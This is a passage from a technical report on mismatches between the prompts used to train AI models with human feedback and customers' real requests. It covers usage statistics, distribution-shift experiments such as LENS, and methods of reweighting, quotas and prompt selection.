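| ChatGPT, June 2025 | 24% | Guidance 29%, information 24% | Programming 4.2% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, September 2025 | Refining content 28.5% | Information 33% | Technical help 14% (February 2026) |
| Claude, February 2026 | No figure | No figure | Coding 35% |

The last figure, from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026), is about eight times ChatGPT's share for programming. The two companies classify tasks differently, but that probably can't explain such a large gap. A dataset that matched the requests of Claude's users would have far too much code to match those of ChatGPT's users, so whether submitted tasks are representative depends on which product's users they are compared with.

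Smaller differences in the table may come entirely from how requests were categorized. OpenAI's 2022 scheme counts InstructGPT's sample request for ideas on regaining enthusiasm for a career as brainstorming, but its ChatGPT research would probably count it as practical guidance. Counts and colleagues put the analysis of Excel data under technical help when they matched their categories to ChatGPT's, though another researcher might reasonably have chosen another category. OpenAI also sorts ChatGPT messages by whether the user is asking for information, wants something done or is expressing a view, and requests about the same subject can fall into any of these groups.

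Counts and colleagues developed their categories partly by having a language model find common purposes in WildChat. If office workers often make requests that are rare in WildChat, a scheme built this way may have no suitable category for them. About 8% of Copilot prompts were labeled ambiguous or "other", and ChatGPT Enterprise also had a large group of messages that didn't fit its main categories. These groups could contain the unusual tasks that a developer most needs to find.

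The sources also count different units, conversations in Clio and messages in the ChatGPT figures. Suppose coding makes up 20% of conversations, with ten messages in each, and all other conversations have four messages. Coding then makes up about 38% of messages, so the same usage would give two very different figures.

Language models assigned most of these labels, and they make mistakes. Hicke and Tomlinson based their labelling instructions on earlier work that measured GPT-4's agreement with people. Cohen's kappa was 0.57 for purpose and 0.70 for subject, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Errors at that rate could easily change a category's share by several percentage points.

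Companies also choose which categories to publish. Gupta and colleagues found explicit material in 10% of WildChat's English conversations, but they note that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic didn't mention erotic content. WildChat may attract more of these requests because it doesn't require an account, or the companies may have included them in a broader category. A developer that relied only on published reports wouldn't know that it needed such prompts to teach the model how to respond.

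### Requests sent by customers' software

Less is known about the requests that businesses send through an API, which lets their own software use a model. OpenAI left production traffic out of InstructGPT's data, Clio excluded business customers, and the study of ChatGPT Enterprise covered only requests made through the product.

Anthropic published one of the first analyses of API traffic in its September 2025 Economic Index, part of a series of reports on how people use Claude. Coding was common both in API requests and in conversations on Claude.ai, but it and office administration made up larger shares of the API traffic. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coding was continuing to move from Claude.ai to the API, where software handles more of the work automatically. A falling share of programming in a chat log may therefore mean that programmers have switched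 to another tool. Counts and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for a decline in programming requests to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduced separate monthly figures for API traffic and for conversations with Claude. Developers could use such figures to set different targets for the two kinds of use. But the figures cover only one company's customers, and a category such as office administration doesn't show what the prompts look like. A person might ask a chatbot to tidy up one invoice, while a company's software sends the same long instruction with 10,000 different invoices.

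Some public data resembles API traffic. Later parts of WildChat contain sudden surges of prompts that follow identical templates, for tasks such as translation and picking out names in a text. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded the months with the most of these prompts because they were studying conversations. For a developer whose customers mainly use the API, the excluded prompts might be more representative than the rest of the dataset.

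## What a mismatch costs and how it can be corrected

A developer whose training prompts differ from its customers' requests can collect better prompts, adjust the data it has, or accept the difference. The choice depends on how much worse a model does on requests unlike its training prompts. The two most direct measurements of this drop come from supervised fine-tuning, not preference training.

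### Training on one group and serving another

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat to build a set of tests called LENS. They took the first prompt and answer from about 479,000 English conversations and divided them in three ways:

- by time, into 12 periods with equal numbers of prompts
- by type of user, into eight groups based on how early people started using the chatbot and how many prompts they sent per day
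- by place, into nine regions, such as California, Paris and Tokyo

In each test, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned two copies of a base model. The mismatched copy learned from one group, such as early users who sent few prompts. The oracle copy learned from the group that supplied the test prompts, such as late users who sent many. Both then answered 100 new prompts from that second group, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. The 192 settings comprised 64 pairings of periods, 56 of user groups and 72 of regions. They used three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and trained 81 models in total.

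The table shows how the mismatched models did against the oracles. The published rates leave 2–3% of comparisons unaccounted for.

| What differed | Similarity (MAUVE) | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

MAUVE measures how much two collections of text overlap. The researchers converted 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts into embeddings, grouped these into clusters, and compared how common each cluster was in the two sets. If P and Q are the two sets of cluster shares, MAUVE mixes them as

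R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

and measures how far P and Q each are from R as λ goes from 0 to 1. After rescaling, these distances trace a curve, and the area under it is the score. A score near 1 means that the two sets have almost the same mix, and a score near 0 means that they hardly overlap. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

Training on older prompts raised the loss rate by only about four percentage points, to 44%, since two equally good models with that many ties would each lose about 41% of comparisons. The effect grew with the delay between training and test periods. For example, a model trained on periods 0–3 and tested on period 7 lost 53% of comparisons and won 30%.

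### Why similar user groups had larger losses

User groups were more alike than time periods as measured by MAUVE, but the loss rate for user groups was twice as high. Much of this difference probably comes from how Seegmiller and Preum trained the oracles.

In the time tests, the oracle trained on all periods up to and including the tested one. If the mismatched model trains on periods 0–2 and the test uses period 5, half of the oracle's data comes from periods 0–2 and only a sixth from period 5. Across all such pairings, about half of the oracle's data comes from the mismatched model's periods and about 13% from the tested period. In the user-group and region tests, all of the oracle's data comes from the tested group or region. The two models' training is therefore much more similar in the time tests.

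MAUVE doesn't capture this because it compares the test prompts with the mismatched model's training prompts but not with the oracle's. Models with the same MAUVE score can lose different shares of their comparisons. The model trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California scored 0.54, the same as the average for mismatches in time, but it lost 77% of comparisons.

Language doesn't explain the puzzle, since all three kinds of test used conversations labelled as English. A few were actually in other languages, including a French prompt from Paris, but they would mainly affect the results for the regions.

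A more serious possibility is that the source of the answers affected the results. WildChat's answers came from both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, according to Ai2, the institute behind the dataset. A model trained on a user group with more GPT-4 answers might write better answers to any prompt. That can't explain why the oracle nearly always won, because the 56 settings cover every pair of user groups in both directions. The group's model would win both as the oracle and as the mismatched model. Better answers could explain some of the effect of time, because those tests always gave the oracle the newer data.

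The oracle may also have learned the habits of individual users. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found that WildChat users quickly settle into a way of phrasing requests, and that wording from their first conversations recurs 5 to 50 times as often as other wording. Seegmiller and Preum kept the test prompts out of the training data, but they don't describe splitting the data by user, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. An oracle trained on a user's other prompts has an advantage it wouldn't have with new users from the same group.

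It is still hard to see why the losses were so large. When GPT-4o picked a winner in the user-group tests, it chose the oracle 98% of the time. OpenAI's raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in only 78% of comparisons, although those two models' training differed far more. The losses also hardly varied between pairs of user groups, whereas groups that differed more should have lost noticeably more if the mismatch in prompts was the cause. The spread in loss rates was two to four percentage points, and chance alone would produce about three with 100 prompts per test. Some unidentified feature of the training or judging may have favoured the oracle, so 88% is a poor estimate of what a developer would lose.

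### Adding prompts from the target

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested the opposite change by adding training data that resembles the test. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere on three mixtures of equal size, with 0%, 30% or 70% Chatbot Arena data. The rest of each mixture came from Cohere's usual data for instructions, mathematics, code and other languages.

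They then tested the models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The Arena-Hard figures are win rates against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Arena data in training | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The first 30% of Arena data added 19.2 percentage points, and the next 40% added only 7.2. A moderate share of matching prompts may therefore provide most of the benefit. But the Arena data included answers as well as prompts, so some of the gain could come from better answers or from a style that GPT-4o rates highly.

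Singh, Nan and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to Arena and didn't generalize. MMLU scores are weak evidence for this, because a multiple-choice test can't show whether the model got better or worse at other open-ended requests, such as editing a report. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the experiment used a fixed test and no human votes, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena.

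Whether such training counts as overfitting depends on what the model will be used for. Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) argues in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* that training on the same kind of task as the test can be a legitimate way to improve a model. The improvement benefits a developer's customers if they ask the kinds of questions Arena users ask. Otherwise, the developer has matched the training tasks to Arena's users instead of its own customers.

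### Mismatches in preference training

Preference training may be less sensitive to a mismatch than LENS suggests. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) cites earlier comparisons in which supervised fine-tuning did worse on unfamiliar prompts, while reinforcement learning improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar ones. But in its own experiments, supervised fine-tuning with suitable data could generalize as well as reinforcement learning, or better.

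In RLHF, a mismatch can occur in the prompts used to train the reward model, those used to train the policy, or both. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), researchers used proximal policy optimization to train a 13-billion-parameter policy on 20,000 prompts from different sources, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. But a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback gave worse results with mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback's own. Matching the policy's prompts to the target seems to help only if the reward model can score the answers accurately.

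The researchers also replaced part of a general set of prompts with mathematics and code. Mathematics and coding scores didn't improve consistently, and the average over all tests fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with each of four reward models. With a policy based on Llama 3, the same change lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9. Changing the proportions of a varied set can therefore make overall results worse.

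*Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals In RLHF* (2024) found a similar trade-off. Adding logic prompts that resembled one test raised scores on that test but lowered them on others. The policy also did better overall when it trained on prompts from the reward model's training data, probably because the reward model scored those answers more accurately.

Unfamiliar answers can mislead a reward model more than unfamiliar prompts. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that translating the prompts into other languages lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 70.3%, while replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered it to 65.7%. Random words are an artificial change, but even with perfectly matched prompts, a reward model could misjudge answers if the policy starts writing in a new way.

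### Quotas and fresh prompts

The most direct way to correct a mismatch is to decide how many prompts of each kind to collect before paying for them. If 40% of customers' requests concern code, a developer buying 10,000 judgements would use 4,000 on coding prompts. The developer also needs raters who can write and judge coding prompts, and Anthropic's workers in 2022 mostly couldn't.

A quota corrects only the balance between the categories it names. A rater who has to write 400 coding prompts may write 400 homework exercises, while customers paste in long programs that don't work. If the developer has real requests, drawing the prompts for each category from them avoids this problem.

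The quotas also need updating as the mix of prompts changes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the share of Arena prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The Chinese share reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but fell to 6.2% by January 2025. A developer that kept its quota at the March peak would, by January, have been collecting more than twice the share of Chinese prompts it needed.

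The style of requests can change too. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of earlier and later prompts and found that the later ones tended to be longer and give more formatting instructions. But they picked the most typical training prompts and the least typical test prompts, so their examples exaggerate the change.

Developers can collect some fresh prompts in each round without discarding the old ones. In January 2025, Arena users repeated 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 word for word, and they probably made many similar requests in different words. LENS can't show how often to refresh the data, because its oracles were trained on a mix of old and new prompts and never on the newest period alone.

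### Reweighting the data

A developer that has already paid for its judgements can give some of them more influence. For each kind of prompt x, the weight is

w(x) = target share of x / collected share of x

and the developer multiplies the loss for each judgement by this weight. Here is an invented example with 10,000 judgements.

| Kind of prompt | Judgements | Collected share | Target share | Weight |
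|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 500 | 5% | 40% | 8 |
| Writing | 3,500 | 35% | 40% | 1.14 |
| Questions | 6,000 | 60% | 20% | 0.33 |

The 500 coding judgements now have as much influence as 4,000 unweighted ones, but they contain no more information than before. If a rater mislabels one of them, the mistake counts as much as 24 judgements on questions.

The effective sample size measures this loss of precision:

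effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 37,240, so the effective sample size is about 2,700. A weighted average of these 10,000 judgements is about as noisy as a plain average of 2,700 collected in the target proportions. This is only a rough guide for a reward model, because what the model learns from judgements on writing and questions can also help it judge code.

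A mismatch can also increase the reward model's errors. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound that multiplies a reward model's error on its training distribution by a coefficient that grows as the policy moves into areas where training data is rare. By a similar calculation, the average error on the target mix in the invented example could be up to 1.9 times the typical (root-mean-square) error on the collected mix.

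Capping the weights at 4 raises the effective sample size to about 4,800 but reduces coding's share of the total weight from 40% to 25%.

Buying more coding judgements works much better. If the developer adds 3,000 of them and recalculates the weights, the effective sample size rises from about 2,700 to about 10,200. Each new judgement adds about 2.5 on average, because it also lowers the weight on the 500 coding judgements the developer already had. A developer who can afford to add judgements in only one category should usually choose the one with the largest weight.

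Weights may also affect neural networks less than the formula implies. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights changed what a network learned early in training, but that this effect faded with more passes through the data if the network could fit every example. The theory in Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, helps explain why. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that, under this theory, weights can still matter when training stops after a limited number of steps. Developers often train reward models for only one or two passes, so the weights probably keep some of their effect.

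Some evidence suggests that weighting works in RLHF, but for answers rather than prompts. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly retrained a reward model, giving more weight to old answers that the current policy was likely to write. This significantly improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks.

The target shares may not be the best training weights either, since some kinds of task need more data than others. According to *AutoMixAlign* (2025), developers who use direct preference optimization on several tasks usually weight the datasets and often have to run many experiments to find a good mixture. The paper proposes a method that adjusts the mixture during training instead.

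In the reinforcement learning stage, a developer can draw coding prompts more often. Repeating a prompt is less wasteful than repeating a judgement, because the policy writes new answers each time. But the reward model still has to score those answers, and in the example it was trained on only 500 judgements about code.

### What reweighting can't fix

If the developer has collected no coding prompts, the formula divides by zero, and there are no coding examples to multiply. Similarly, the guarantee in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) for a new mix of prompts holds only if the ratio of new to old shares stays below some limit, so every kind of prompt in the new mix must already appear in the training data.

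A task can also be missing within a category. Suppose all 500 coding prompts ask for short Python functions, while customers mostly want help with large programs. The weight of 8 gives short functions 40% of the influence on training, so the totals look right even though the developer has no data on large programs. Finer categories would expose the gap, but each would contain fewer judgements and the weights would become more extreme.

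The weights are only as accurate as the estimate of the target. If 5% of a developer's prompts are about code, matching ChatGPT's share for programming in June 2025 would require a weight of 0.84, while matching Claude's share for coding in February 2026 would require 7. When the future mix is uncertain, developers can use methods like those in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), which are designed to keep performance from falling when the tasks change. These methods can prepare a model for a different mix of familiar tasks, but they can't supply information about what customers want from a task it has never seen.

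### When to collect an unrepresentative set

Matching real use can conflict with choosing informative tasks, because common requests are often easy. Developers who filter prompts by pass rate therefore create a mismatch on purpose.

A rough way to decide what to collect next is to estimate, for each kind of prompt,

benefit = share of requests × expected fall in the failure rate × cost of a failure

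and divide by the price of the judgements.

Suppose 60% of requests are simple factual questions, which the model gets wrong 0.5% of the time, and 5% ask for help with faulty code, which it gets wrong 40% of the time. Fixing every error on the factual questions would improve the answers to only 0.3% of all requests. If 1,000 new judgements cut the failure rate on faulty code from 40% to 30%, they would improve the answers to 0.5% of all requests. The developer should therefore make requests for help with faulty code far more than 5% of its new prompts, as long as raters can judge the answers.

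Rare requests can also deserve extra data when mistakes on them are harmful. Questions about drug interactions might make up one in a thousand requests, but a wrong answer could do more harm than hundreds of dull product descriptions.

A representative set is the safer choice when a developer doesn't yet know where its model fails. It also makes sense when the reward model is too weak to score specialized tasks reliably, as in the mathematics experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

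Even if the training prompts are deliberately unrepresentative, the main test set should match real use. Suppose extra training on faulty code lowers the failure rate on those prompts by ten percentage points but raises it by one point on everything else. In a test where half the prompts involve faulty code, the model appears to improve by 4.5 points. In real use, where such prompts make up 5% of requests, it gets worse by 0.45 points. Rare tasks also need a separate test, because a representative sample of 1,000 prompts would contain only about one question on drug interactions.
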